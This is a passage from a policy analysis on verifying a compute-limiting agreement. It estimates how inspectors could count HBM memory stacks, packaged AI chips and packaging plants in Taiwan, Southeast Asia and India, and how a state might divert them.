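The same computing power can thus take from about 330,000 to 1.3 million stacks. If negotiators had fixed the ratio at five stacks per H100-equivalent, a state could have diverted enough memory for a forbidden run on newer chips while inspectors believed it had far too little. Negotiators would have to update the ratio with every product generation. To be safe, they should base it on the chip that uses the fewest stacks for its speed among those the state could plausibly make or obtain.

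Counting gigabytes instead of stacks wouldn't remove the problem. An H100 has 80 gigabytes. Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, has 288, or about 115 for each H100-equivalent. From the H100 to the B300, stacks per unit of computing power fell by over a third, while gigabytes per unit rose by almost half. Capacity per stack is also changing, as Samsung offers twelve-layer HBM4 stacks with 24 to 36 gigabytes and plans sixteen-layer stacks with up to 48, according to Verdict's *Samsung begins mass production and customer shipments of HBM4*.

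The memory shortage could also change how much memory each chip uses. Early reports gave Nvidia's planned Rubin Ultra chip 1 terabyte, but Epoch AI cites later reports that Nvidia is considering versions with as little as 192 gigabytes. If Nvidia built the smallest version, an inspectorate that assumed 1 terabyte per chip would greatly underestimate how many chips a given supply of memory could support.

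World production of HBM is so large that small errors matter. If Nvidia's 5.9 million chips in 2026 use eight stacks each, Nvidia will need about 47 million stacks that year. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia takes 52 percent of the world's HBM, which implies a total of roughly 90 million stacks. A diversion of 512,000 stacks would be about two days' output. If makers falsely reported an extra one percent of their stacks as scrap, they could hide around 900,000 a year. Inspectors would have to test or destroy rejected stacks, as they would with rejected logic dies.

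### Small enough to store

Each memory stack in an H100 is about a square centimeter in area and less than a millimeter thick. The 800,000 stacks for 160,000 H100s would fill about 58 liters, roughly as much as a large hiking backpack. Trays and boxes would take up several times that, but the whole shipment would still fit in a small van. Inspectors couldn't use satellites or electricity records to find it.

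Honest companies also stockpile high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026, and Epoch AI assumes that the part meant for AI chips was mainly HBM. At $15 a gigabyte, even $2 billion would buy about 3.7 million stacks of 36 gigabytes each. Since a stockpile of that size would be normal, an inspector who found one would need to know whether it was in the accounts.

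The best-documented case of deliberate stockpiling came before US export controls on HBM sales to China took full effect in December 2024. The US government announced the controls on 2 December and required full compliance by 31 December. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates. It puts Samsung's direct supply at 11.4 million stacks and the total from all sources at 13 million. AI Frontiers also gives a total of 13 million but attributes all of it to Samsung, with 6 million stacks shipped before the announcement and 7 million after. The two accounts may share a source, so their agreement on the total is only weak confirmation.

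Some reports of the stockpile refer to chips, and AI Frontiers refers to dies in its forecast of Chinese production in 2026, also 7 million. An eight-layer stack contains eight DRAM dies, so the difference matters, but the processor counts show that all these figures are for stacks. Huawei's Ascend 910C processor uses eight stacks, so 13 million stacks are enough for 1.6 million processors, the number that both accounts give. Thirteen million single dies would be enough for only about 200,000. In AI Frontiers' forecast, 7 million stacks at eight per processor and 70 percent yield likewise make about 600,000 processors, the number it gives.

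The price is also consistent with the 7 million being stacks rather than single dies. Epoch AI values them at about $1.4 billion, or $200 each. That is $12.50 a gigabyte for a 16-gigabyte stack. For a 2-gigabyte die, it would be $100 a gigabyte, several times the $15 that Epoch AI assumes in its smuggling estimate.

These stacks supported Chinese chip production for more than a year. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of that year. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei still had enough at the start of 2026 for about 280,000 more Ascend 910Cs. That estimate assumes that Huawei received 80 percent of the 13 million stacks and lost a fifth of them in packaging. The result depends on these assumptions, and only a physical count could establish how many stacks were left.

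According to AI Frontiers, the US government signaled the controls for nine months before announcing them, which gave Chinese buyers plenty of warning. Negotiations over a compute agreement would probably give much longer notice, and a state that expected limits could buy memory throughout the talks. To set a baseline, inspectors would therefore need the memory makers' past sales records as well as a count on the first day. The records would show who had bought the stacks, and each buyer could then account for them.

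A stack can also return to the supply after inspectors have counted it inside a chip. The 2024 controls restricted loose stacks but allowed chips that already contained HBM if the chips were below a speed limit. Several Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung memory loosely to very simple processors, which let buyers in China remove and reuse the memory. Patel and colleagues believe this trade stopped after they exposed it. An agreement would also need rules for broken and retired AI chips, since a state might be able to recover their memory. If each stack had an electronic serial number that inspectors could read inside a finished chip, they could detect a stack that had been reused in a second chip.

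### AI chips without HBM

Some AI chips don't use HBM. The most important current example is Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which Epoch AI thinks uses something close to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower type of DRAM common in phones. Huawei reportedly plans to ship 750,000 of them in 2026, half of its expected AI chip production. Inspectors who counted only HBM would miss these chips.

The 950PR performs 2 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second and moves 1.6 terabytes of data a second to and from its memory. Nvidia's B300 performs 13.5 quadrillion operations and moves 8 terabytes. But the 950PR has the same logic dies as the 950DT, which is about half as fast as an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. By that measure, 750,000 chips equal about 380,000 H100s, more than twice the 160,000 that inspectors would need to be able to detect.

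Slow memory limits what a chip can do well. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, the stage in which a model processes a prompt. During prefill, the chip does many calculations on each piece of data, so it spends less time waiting for memory. When the model generates its answer, it must reread its parameters for each new piece of text, and slow memory delays the output. Patel and colleagues argued in 2025 that ordinary DRAM was unsuitable for leading language models partly because reinforcement learning, a common training method, requires a model to generate a lot of text. A state could still use such chips for other calculations, or accept a slower run. If the 950PRs achieved only half the utilization assumed for the 160,000 figure, 750,000 of them would still be enough.

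According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell has the same 4-bit speed and memory bandwidth as the 950PR but uses GDDR7, a type of graphics memory. Epoch AI wouldn't be surprised if American AI companies were using it for prefill. A strict limit on HBM would give designers everywhere a reason to make more such chips, although Huawei's published plans through 2029 otherwise rely on faster memory.

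Other designs keep their working data in SRAM, which is memory built into the logic die. SRAM is very fast but takes up much more silicon than HBM for the same amount of data. Cerebras, an American company, makes processors the size of a whole wafer with SRAM spread across them. A count of HBM would miss these processors, so inspectors would need to count logic wafers at fabs as well as HBM. That count would include the Cerebras processors, and inspectors could also spot the logic dies of the 950PR.

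Future packages may be harder to count. Samsung plans a product called zHBM that stacks memory directly on a processor, according to The Korea Herald's *Samsung touts strong HBM4 response as AI memory race sizzles*. Inspectors could still count the memory if it arrived as a finished stack. But if the maker bonded individual DRAM dies onto the processor, there would be no separate stack, and inspectors would have to count the dies or wait to count the finished chip.

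## Are advanced packaging plants the best place to count finished chips?

A packaging plant is the first place where each item shipped is one AI chip, so a count there converts easily into computing power. But packaging is easier to set up in secret than logic fabrication, so an accurate count at the declared plants could miss chips packaged elsewhere.

### From interposer to tested chip

TSMC's CoWoS process starts with the interposer, the layer that wires the logic dies to their memory. In the original version, a fab prints the wiring on a silicon wafer and makes vertical connections through the silicon. One exposure covers at most 858 square millimeters, an area called a reticle, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*. Most AI chips need a larger interposer, so the fab stitches several exposures together. The interposer in Nvidia's A100 is about 1,600 square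 millimeters, according to packaging analyst Vardaman's *Trends and Infrastructure for AI* (2025).

Bonding machines place the logic dies and HBM stacks on a wafer of interposers, and solder bumps, spaced 54 thousandths of a millimeter apart on an H200, connect them. The plant then saws the wafer into units and mounts each one on an organic substrate, a small board whose wider-spaced contacts connect the chip to a server. The last step is final testing, which is getting slower. Nvidia's Blackwell chips reportedly take three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, and its Rubin chips could take seven times as long, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

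Other versions connect the parts differently. The table draws on IFP and Vardaman.

| Process | What connects logic and memory | AI chips that use it |
|---|---|---|
| CoWoS-S | One silicon interposer | Nvidia H100 and H200, Google TPU v7, AMD MI355X, Microsoft Maia 100 |
| CoWoS-L | Small silicon bridges set in an organic interposer | Nvidia Blackwell and Rubin |
| CoWoS-R | An organic interposer without bridges | Amazon Trainium2 |
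| Intel EMIB | Silicon bridges set in the substrate, with no interposer | Intel's older Ponte Vecchio |

Epoch AI's *Methodology* instead lists Amazon's Trainium chips under CoWoS-S. In March 2026, IFP wrote that chips with EMIB were not yet being mass-produced, although Nvidia was reportedly considering it for Feynman, the generation after Rubin. Google and Amazon might also use a newer version, EMIB-T, for their own chips, according to TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS*. Samsung has a rival process called I-Cube, but nearly every major AI chip uses CoWoS. TSMC is also developing panel-level packaging, which replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel. NOWnews reports that the company hopes this will cut costs.

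### One package, one chip

Counting packages avoids having to work out how many dies make up a chip. An H200 has one logic die. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) describes a dismantled Blackwell chip with two logic dies and eight HBM stacks. One version of AMD's MI300 has thirteen logic dies. A count of dies would need a different conversion for each design, but each of these packages is one chip.

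The plant also brings all the parts of the chip together. It could record the serial numbers of the logic dies and HBM stacks in each package and link them to the package's own serial number. An inspector who later found the chip in a data center could then trace both its logic dies and its memory. CoWoS-S interposers provide another check because the maker designs each one for a particular processor. A plant that received 50,000 H200 interposers couldn't have used them to make a different processor.

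Packages still differ in size and speed. A Blackwell chip is worth about 2.5 H100-equivalents, and TSMC plans packages with 20 HBM stacks for 2028. If an agreement limited the number of packages without weighting them by speed, designers would make bigger ones. Some packages also aren't AI chips. AMD's Venice server processor, for example, uses CoWoS too, according to DonanımHaber's *TSMC talebe yetişemiyor*. Vardaman estimates that AI accounted for 59 percent of assembly revenue for high-performance computing in 2024 and will reach 79 percent in 2028. Inspectors could usually tell AI chips from other chips by looking for HBM, but they would miss AI chips that never pass through a CoWoS line, such as those on Nvidia cards that carry graphics memory on the circuit board.

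Firms would probably object less to inspectors in a packaging plant than in a fab. TSMC keeps its logic yields secret but announces its packaging yields, which exceed 98 percent for its largest current CoWoS packages, according to *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium* (Chang and Chao, 2026). Anyone who buys a finished chip can also dismantle it and see its layout, though the layouts of unreleased chips would still need protection.

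### From wafers to finished chips

Outsiders estimate packaging output in wafers, so they need to know how many packages fit on each one:

finished chips = CoWoS wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield

Epoch AI's price estimates imply roughly 15 Blackwell chips per wafer. It puts the price of a CoWoS-L wafer at $17,000, and *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts packaging at about $1,100 per chip. The $1,100 is TSMC's packaging revenue per working chip, so the 15 already allows for failures. The chip's dimensions are consistent with this estimate. Two dies of about 800 square millimeters each and eight memory stacks of 121 each cover around 2,570 square millimeters. A wafer has 27 times that area, but gaps between the parts and waste at the round edge use up much of it.

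At 15 chips per wafer, 10,000 wafers yield 150,000 B200s, or 375,000 H100-equivalents. If the packaging yield is 90 percent, the plant's accounts should look like this:

| Item | Used | In finished chips | In failed packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages | 166,700 | 150,000 | 16,700 |
| Logic dies | 333,300 | 300,000 | 33,300 |
| HBM stacks | 1,333,300 | 1,200,000 | 133,300 |

To hide 1,000 finished chips, the operator would also have to remove 2,000 dies and 8,000 memory stacks from the records. TSMC makes and packages the dies, so it could falsify both sets of figures. But the stacks come from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron, so those companies' shipping records are the better independent check.

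Inspectors should count the packages themselves, because estimates based on wafers are too rough. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Wafer ASP Reportedly Nears 7nm* (2026) gives an average price of around $10,000 for a CoWoS wafer. At $1,100 a chip, that would mean nine chips per wafer instead of 15, so 10,000 wafers would yield 90,000 chips instead of 150,000. The difference of 60,000 is almost enough for a six-month training run of 10^27 operations, which needs 64,000 Blackwells. The number of packages per wafer will also fall as packages grow. TSMC now makes them at 5.5 reticles and plans 14 reticles for 2028. By area alone, a wafer has room for at most 14 of the smaller packages or five of the larger ones, and the real numbers will be lower.

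Failed packages need the same care as rejected dies. Epoch AI modeled Blackwell's packaging yield as 65 to 95 percent and assumed that nobody can recover the dies or memory from a failed package. But a package with one bad memory stack might still be useful to a government, even if Nvidia couldn't sell it. Suppose TSMC packaged 130,000 wafers a month, all for Blackwell. An operator who falsely reported 1 percent of the chips as failures would gain 19,500 a month, or 64,000 in a little over three months.

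Inspectors would also need to count the chips before they leave for a separate test house, because a cheater could divert them without final testing. When 98 percent of packages work, very few of the diverted chips would be defective.

### How much capacity, and at how many sites?

TSMC vice president Jun He said in August that the company has ten advanced packaging plants, according to UDN's *台積電先進封裝加速進擊 多家AI客戶良率穩定超過98%* (2026). DonanımHaber lists five packaging and test facilities in Taiwan, perhaps because some sites have more than one plant. Estimates of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2026 range from just over 106,000 wafers a month to TrendForce's 120,000 to 140,000. They may differ partly because some are averages for the year and others are year-end levels. At 130,000 wafers a month, TSMC could package 64,000 Blackwells in about a day.

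The forecasts for 2027 are even higher. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs* cites more than 200,000 wafers a month, and Tom's Hardware reports a target of 227,000. TecnoAndroid reports a slower forecast of 260,000 by the end of 2028.

| Company and place | Work | Capacity or start date |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Taiwan | CoWoS packaging | About 106,000 to 140,000 wafers a month in 2026 |
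| TSMC's subcontractors | CoWoS-type packaging | 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month of new capacity |
| Amkor, United States | CoWoS-type packaging | 2028 |
| TSMC, Arizona | Advanced packaging | 2029 |
| GlobalFoundries, Malta, New York | Silicon interposers only | First half of 2028 |
| Intel, all sites | EMIB-T | Equivalent of 15,000 to 20,000 wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028 |

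For now, TSMC flies the wafers it makes in Arizona to Taiwan for packaging. The Vanguard USA's *GlobalFoundries lands $2B TSMC interposer deal in New York* reports that TSMC has broken ground on its own packaging plant in Arizona. Yet TSMC's chairman told investors in October that the company was still evaluating U.S. packaging capacity and discussing specifications with customers, so the 2029 date may change. Until the American plants open, Taiwan's cooperation will matter as much for counting packages as for counting logic dies.

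Subcontracting makes a complete count harder. If TrendForce's figures are right, TSMC's partners will have about 30 percent of CoWoS-type capacity, and inspectors who visited only TSMC would miss that share. SPIL, a subsidiary of the Taiwanese packaging company ASE, has licensed CoWoS-S and has the equipment to build H100s and H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shifts to CoWoS-L packaging for Blackwell GPU production ramp-up*. The American company Amkor has handled most of the packaging of H200s for China, IFP reports, and nobody outside the company knows how much it can package. Powertech and King Yuan in Taiwan are taking orders that TSMC can't fill. Similar plants are spreading in Malaysia, Singapore, Vietnam and India.

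The subcontractors package many ordinary chips too, so inspectors would have to find the right production lines inside large factories. A single chip may also pass through several companies. From 2028, GlobalFoundries could make the interposer in New York, Amkor could attach the dies and memory, and a third company could run the final test. To avoid counting the chip twice or missing it, an agreement could require the plant that attaches the memory to record the chip, and inspectors could then check that record against the tester's.

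### Could a state hide a packaging plant?

An undeclared packaging plant would be much easier to build than an undeclared fab, mainly because of the machines involved. A leading-edge fab needs EUV machines that cost more than $150 million each, while a CoWoS line needs none. Interposers need lithography, but an older fab can print them. GlobalFoundries, which gave up developing leading-edge processes years ago, expects to be making interposers in volume about a year and a half after signing its contract with TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US*.

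Fabs also cost far more in total than packaging plants. CNAS puts TSMC's investment in Arizona at $165 billion, which includes six fabs. Even if a third of the money went on other things, each fab would cost about $18 billion. SK Hynix's memory-stacking plant in Indiana, which does work similar to a CoWoS plant's, costs about $4 billion. A secret plant could be far smaller than either. At the prices Epoch AI gives, TSMC would charge only about $70 million to package 64,000 Blackwells. A secret plant would cost more than that because it would have to buy its own equipment for a short run.

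Construction is faster when a suitable building already exists. By December 2024, TSMC had bought a display factory in Tainan from Innolux and planned small-scale packaging there by the end of 2025, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024). Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* projects that the site will pass 40,000 wafers a month by late 2026. A new fab, by comparison, takes at least three years to reach mass production. Packaging plants on new sites aren't always quick, as the dates in Arizona show. Packaging equipment now takes up to eight months to arrive, up from three to six months before the current shortage.

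Satellite images could show the largest plants being built. TSMC, for example, is turning sugarcane fields in Chiayi county into one of the world's largest packaging bases (Qin and Yang, 2026, *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*). The images would show much less if a company refitted an old factory. A secret plant that packaged 64,000 Blackwells in six months would process about 710 wafers a month, less than 2 percent of what Borecraft expects from the Tainan site. If floor area and electricity use fell in proportion, the plant would fit inside an ordinary industrial building and its power use would look ordinary too. A fab is harder to shrink because even a small one needs the full range of machines.

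The chips would be easier to detect once they were running. Each B200 draws about 1,000 watts, so 64,000 would draw about 64 megawatts, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers.

Equipment records would help less for packaging than for lithography, because no company dominates packaging equipment the way ASML dominates lithography. The Machine Behind AI, an anonymous online guide, lists Besi and ASMPT for bonding, Disco for cutting and thinning wafers, KLA and Camtek for inspection, and Advantest and Teradyne for testing. TechSpot names GPTC and Scientech as likely suppliers of wet-processing machines. Many of these companies also sell to plants that make ordinary chips. The guide identifies one sole supplier, Ajinomoto of Japan, which makes the insulating film in the substrates. But that film also goes into ordinary computer processors, so a modest extra order wouldn't look suspicious.

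Skill is a bigger obstacle than equipment. He says that once a package exceeds three reticles, it interacts much more with the circuit board and cooling around it, and TSMC has to repeat its checks for each new source of substrates. Intel has long experience with its own process and reportedly gets yields of about 90 percent from EMIB-T. If a secret plant managed only 50 percent, it would need 256,000 logic dies and about a million HBM stacks to make 64,000 Blackwells. The low yield wouldn't stop a determined government, but it would double the number of parts missing from the accounts at fabs and memory plants.

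### Parts that nobody has joined yet

A packaging count doesn't include dies and memory still in storage. Nvidia had $8.8 billion of unfinished products in January 2026, and Epoch AI assumes that 30 percent of the units were logic dies that hadn't entered packaging. If three-quarters of the value was for AI chips and they cost about the same as B200s, those dies would have been enough to make roughly 400,000 chips, or six times the 64,000.

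With enough memory and packaging capacity, a state could turn such a stock into finished chips in about eight weeks, instead of the six months it takes to make them from blank wafers. The packaging plants' accounts would show no discrepancy until the state began packaging the stock.

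## How quickly is packaging capacity spreading to Southeast Asia and India?

Companies are opening chip packaging plants across Southeast Asia and India, but most of these plants handle phone, car and memory chips. As of early December 2026, Intel's new plant in Penang, Malaysia, is the only major one with a known plan to join logic dies to HBM. Its first phase is just starting, so inspectors would have few AI packaging sites to visit in the region today, but they could have more within two or three years.

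### Three activities that news reports mix together

Conventional assembly plants attach a die to a base, connect it with fine wires or solder bumps, seal it and test it. The advanced packaging plants that matter for counting AI chips join logic dies to HBM. Server plants install the finished chips in servers.

Packaging statistics often count conventional and advanced plants together. Malaysia has nearly 13 percent of the world market for chip packaging, assembly and testing, according to Evertiq's *Intel to invest additional $208 million in Malaysia* (2025). Most of that is conventional work, so the figure is a poor guide to how many AI chips the country could complete.

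Plants described as "advanced" don't necessarily package AI chips either. Chipbond, a Taiwanese company, had opened a $200 million plant in Penang by early 2026. Evertiq's *Chipbond opens advanced semiconductor facility in Penang* (2026) describes the plant's processes as advanced, but they consist of adding solder bumps to wafers and making packages barely larger than the die inside. The plant's initial capacity is 10,000 wafers and 100 million small packages a month, and none of this work involves HBM.

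Conventional plants might still be able to package some AI chips that don't use HBM, such as Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000. A plant that can attach a large die by its solder bumps, a method called flip chip, could in principle package these chips without an advanced packaging line. Several of the region's conventional plants have flip-chip equipment.

Each server plant is another place where someone could divert AI chips, though it doesn't add to the number of chips. Wiwynn assembles servers in the Malaysian state of Johor, and Quanta assembles them in Thailand. Inspectors could treat each plant as a material balance area, matching the serial numbers of the chips that arrive with those in the servers that leave.

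### Malaysia

Intel broke ground on its Penang plant, PG18, at the end of 2021. It has 710,000 square feet of clean room on two floors, according to 聯合新聞網's *英特爾檳城先進封裝廠啟動 兩年擬投27億美元裝機*. Intel plans to spend about $2.7 billion on tools and automation there in 2027 and 2028, which suggests that much of the equipment has yet to arrive. That article reports that the first phase is already running, but 聯合新聞網's *砸27億美元擴產！英特爾三大HBM廠完成認證 挑戰台積先進封裝霸主地位* reports that it will start by the end of the year. Both report that an opening ceremony is expected in January 2027.

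PG18 will join logic to HBM with EMIB, Intel's alternative to CoWoS. Intel has started making its first products with the newer version, EMIB-T. It has approved HBM from three suppliers and expects output to grow quickly in 2027. The first EMIB-T products may not come from Penang, because Intel already makes advanced packages in volume in New Mexico.

The plant will also use Foveros Direct, which stacks dies vertically. Lee Seok-hee, who runs advanced packaging at Intel, says the industry is interested in stacking DRAM directly on logic dies. Doing this in Penang would make memory as hard to count there as Samsung's planned zHBM could.

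Intel hasn't announced how many AI chips PG18 could package. Suppose Penang had capacity equivalent to 20,000 wafers a month, a little under half of the EMIB-T capacity forecast for all Intel sites in 2028. At 15 Blackwell-sized packages per wafer, it could complete 300,000 packages a month. Packaging the 64,000 Blackwells needed for a six-month training run of 10^27 operations would then take about six days. Intel's first EMIB-T products are larger than a Blackwell, so the plant would make fewer of them, but each would probably have more computing power.

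Intel's PG18 plant in Malaysia took five years to reach its first phase, but other companies wouldn't necessarily need that long. Intel slowed construction because by 2023 it could see that neither its own products nor outside customers would fill the plant, according to Hardwareluxx's *Packaging in Malaysia*. CRN Asia's *Intel's Malaysian packaging complex set for first-phase operations this year* reports that a later restructuring also put the project in doubt. The delay therefore had more to do with demand for Intel's packaging than with how hard the plant was to build.

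ASE, a Taiwanese company and the world's largest chip packager, opened its fifth Penang plant in February 2025. ASE invested about $300 million, according to 洪's *日月光檳城新廠啟用 佈局AI新應用商機*, and says the plant will improve its advanced packaging and help it meet demand for AI. Evertiq's *ASE expands its chip packaging and testing capacity* reports that the company plans to expand the site from 1 million to 3.4 million square feet. But ASE hasn't announced plans to join logic to HBM there.

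ASE's investments suggest that its AI packaging will stay mostly in Taiwan for now. Its subsidiary SPIL is a major packager of Nvidia's AI chips, and ASE is investing about $3 billion in two plants in Kaohsiung, ten times what it spent on its new Penang plant. According to UA.News' *ASE invests $3.05 billion in two plants in Taiwan*, the first is a former display factory that ASE bought in July and opened within months. But ASE might be able to convert a building just as quickly in Penang, where it already has trained staff.

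### Singapore, Vietnam, the Philippines and Thailand

Micron is opening a $7 billion plant in Singapore that it calls an HBM advanced packaging facility. The plant will stack memory dies but won't join the stacks to processors, so inspectors should count it with the memory lines. Micron moved in the first production machine on 19 November 2026 and expects the first output in early 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *美光新加坡HBM先進封裝廠首部機台移入 2027年初首批產出* (2026). That fits Micron's (2026) January forecast that the plant would add meaningfully to its HBM supply in 2027. On the same site, Micron is building a fab for NAND, the memory used for storage, with output due in the second half of 2028. Inspectors wouldn't need to give that fab the same attention, since NAND can't replace HBM.

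Singapore could soon matter to a count of HBM. Micron had an estimated 18 percent of the HBM market in the second quarter of 2026, according to *마이크론, HBM4 증설 속 대만 신공장 차질…삼성·SK 추격 변수* (권, 2026). If that were also its share of the roughly 90 million stacks the world makes in a year, Micron would make about 16 million. If Singapore made a quarter of those, or about 4 million a year, it would produce the 512,000 stacks needed for 64,000 Blackwells in less than seven weeks.

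Vietnam's largest new packaging plant belongs to the American company Amkor, which opened it in Bac Ninh province in October 2023. Amkor has since raised its planned investment from about $520 million to $1.6 billion. Bạch Dương (2026), in *Nhà máy bán dẫn 1,6 tỷ USD tại Việt Nam*, reports that the plant makes about 675 million units a year and that Amkor wants permission to make 1.2 billion. The environment ministry has already approved an eventual 3.6 billion. Vietnam Investment Review's *Amkor Technology seeks LPG priority for semiconductor plant* gives the current capacity as 420 million units. Amkor's environmental report gives 420 tonnes as the weight of the 1.2 billion units, so someone may have confused the two figures.

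The plant's 675 million units weigh about 236 tonnes, an average of 0.35 grams each. The silicon alone in one Blackwell weighs about 4 grams, so the typical product in Bac Ninh must be a much smaller chip. Still, inspectors couldn't use the average to rule out AI chips, because 64,000 Blackwells would be about one in every 10,000 units the plant makes.

Like ASE, Amkor is putting its large AI investments elsewhere. In September 2026, it announced that it now plans to spend about $12 billion on an advanced packaging campus in Arizona, more than seven times its investment in Vietnam. It is also expanding in Gwangju, South Korea, to meet demand for AI packaging, according to Evertiq's *Amkor breaks ground on new building in South Korea* (2026). Intel is concentrating its assembly and testing in Malaysia and at its plant in Vietnam, according to Kamel's *Intel To Consolidate Chip Assembly And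 Test Operations In Malaysia* (2025).

In the Philippines, ASE plans to add 26,000 square meters to its plant in Cavite province. The plant has about 825 workers and serves makers of cars, industrial equipment and connected devices, according to *ASE eyes 26,000-sqm expansion in Philippines* (Tabile, 2026). Thailand also has conventional assembly companies, such as Hana and Stars Microelectronics, but its server plants currently matter more for an AI chip count.

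### India

India's largest packaging project is Tata Electronics' plant at Jagiroad in Assam, which is designed to make up to 48 million chips a day. The company's chief executive, Randhir Thakur, lists three kinds of packaging: wire bond, flip chip and integrated systems packaging, which puts several components in one package. Tata plans to make modules for Qualcomm's car customers there. It also names AI as a market but hasn't announced a line for joining logic chips to HBM.

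The opening of Tata's plant at Jagiroad has slipped by about a year and a half. When construction began in 2024, officials expected the first phase to open by mid-2025, according to India Today NE's *Assam*. In February 2025, The Assam Tribune's *Semiconductor unit at Jagiroad to begin production in 2026* gave the date as early 2026. By October 2026, Tata was making pilot chips and planned to start commercial production in December or January, according to Indian Defense News' *48 Million Chips A Day* (2026). Full output could take another one to two years.

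Tata prepared for its Assam plant at a smaller one in Vemagal, Karnataka, which had begun limited commercial shipments by May 2026. The company planned to send a team and hundreds of machines from Vemagal to Assam by September, according to Indian Defense News' *TATA Electronics To Begin Chip Packaging At ₹27,120‑Crore Assam Facility* (2026). Packaging machines can therefore move between sites within a few months, so inspectors would have to track individual machines as well as buildings.

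Two plants at Sanand, in Gujarat, do more conventional work. Micron's plant assembles and tests memory and storage products using wafers from its other factories. CG Semi, a venture led by India's CG Power with Renesas of Japan and Stars Microelectronics of Thailand, opened a pilot line in August 2025. Neither company has announced plans to package AI chips there.

India could still add such a line by 2030. Tata has signed partnerships with ASMPT and Besi, which both supply bonding machines for AI packaging. Tata would have to learn the process and find customers willing to risk expensive dies and memory on a newcomer, which would probably take longer than buying the machines.

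### Which plants could complete AI chips by 2030?

The table shows which plants could join logic chips to HBM, as of early December 2026. "Announced" means the company has said it plans to do this. "Possible" and "unlikely" are judgments based on the plant's current work, its owner's experience and the time left to install a new line.

| Plant | Opening | Now | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
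| Intel, Penang | First phase around December 2026 | Unconfirmed | Yes (announced) | Yes (announced) |
| ASE, Penang | February 2025 | No sign of it | Possible | Possible |
| Chipbond, Penang | By early 2026 | No | Unlikely | Possible |
| Micron, Singapore | Early 2027 (announced) | No | No, HBM stacks only | No, HBM stacks only |
| Amkor, Bac Ninh | October 2023 | No sign of it | Possible | Possible |
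| ASE, Cavite | Running since the 1990s | No | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Tata, Jagiroad | December 2026 or January 2027 (announced) | No | Unlikely | Possible |
| CG Semi, Sanand | Pilot line in August 2025 | No | Unlikely | Possible |
| Micron, Sanand | Early 2026 | No | Unlikely | Unlikely |

Announced dates can slip for reasons unrelated to technology. Micron planned to open a new plant in Taoyuan, Taiwan, in 2028, but 권 cites a Bloomberg report that a labor dispute has effectively stopped construction. Companies can also expand with less notice by adding a line to an existing plant instead of constructing a new building.

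The clearest early sign that a plant was starting to package AI chips would be its first delivery of HBM. Inspectors with access to the memory makers' shipping records could notice the new destination before the plant completed many chips. This method would miss AI chips that don't use HBM and those that use Chinese or stockpiled HBM.

### Reaching plants through their owners

These nine plants are in five countries, and inspectors would need each government's permission to enter them. American companies own four of the plants, Taiwanese companies own three and Indian companies control two. If the United States and Taiwan required their companies to report on factories abroad, those reports would cover seven of the nine even before Malaysia, Singapore, Vietnam or the Philippines joined an agreement.

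Each owner could regularly report to the inspectorate the dies and HBM it received, the packages it shipped, the parts it scrapped and the bonding machines it has. This duty should cover all flip-chip plants, including those that don't yet handle AI chips, so that a new line would show up in the reports. American rules on servicing chipmaking equipment in China already bind American companies outside the United States, so there is a precedent for governing what a company does abroad.

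Inspectors could check part of each account without entering the plant, because many of the parts come from other countries. Intel, for example, makes its EMIB bridges in New Mexico and gets its HBM from other companies. Suppose PG18 reported 100,000 packages with eight stacks each, while the memory makers reported sending it 850,000 stacks. The plant would have to explain the other 50,000, which would be enough for 6,250 more packages. If it said they were in storage or had failed, inspectors would still have to check in person.

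At that point the inspectors would need Malaysia's consent. Intel's headquarters can order its Penang staff to send records, but it can't give foreign inspectors the right to enter Malaysia. Malaysia could also forbid companies to share the records, especially if it saw the agreement as an attempt by larger countries to control its industry. Penang's government wants Intel's help to move into advanced packaging, so it might object to rules that made new lines harder to open. Host countries might accept an agreement more readily if it gave them access to the reports on their own plants and a share of the inspection jobs.

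Reaching Tata's and CG Semi's plants in India through their owners would still mean going through India. Its national and state governments are also paying for about half of Tata's Jagiroad plant, 14,044 crore rupees of a planned 27,000 crore, according to India Today NE's *Assam clears Rs 3,789 crore support for Tata semiconductor plant at Jagiroad*. This gives them leverage over Tata, but also a reason to protect the plant from restrictions that competitors elsewhere don't face.

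Ownership can also change. In 2016 AMD sold 85 percent of its Penang packaging plant to Tongfu Microelectronics, a Chinese company. If an agreement placed duties only on American and Taiwanese owners, a sale like this would take a plant out of the accounts even though its machines stayed in place. Home governments could approve sales only if the buyer accepted the same duties, but they couldn't do this for plants that Chinese companies already own. These include Tongfu's plant and factories in Malaysia owned by Unisem, whose largest shareholder is the Chinese packaging company Huatian.

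If China joined the agreement, Beijing could require Tongfu and Huatian to report too. Inspectors would still want Malaysia's consent to visit, because otherwise they would depend on China's account of its own companies. If China stayed out, member states could tell their HBM makers and toolmakers not to supply plants that refused to report. That would make it hard for a Chinese-owned plant to package leading chips, though it could still use Chinese memory or make flip-chip products that need no HBM. AMD's remaining 15 percent stake in the Penang plant might give Washington some information, but as a minority owner AMD couldn't let inspectors in if Tongfu and the Malaysian government objected.

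## Can data centers be found and counted well enough on their own?

Inspectors inside a data center can count its chips accurately, and outsiders can already find many of the largest AI sites without any treaty. But a state could spread enough chips for a forbidden training run among twenty ordinary buildings, and nobody has a reliable way to spot such small sites from outside.

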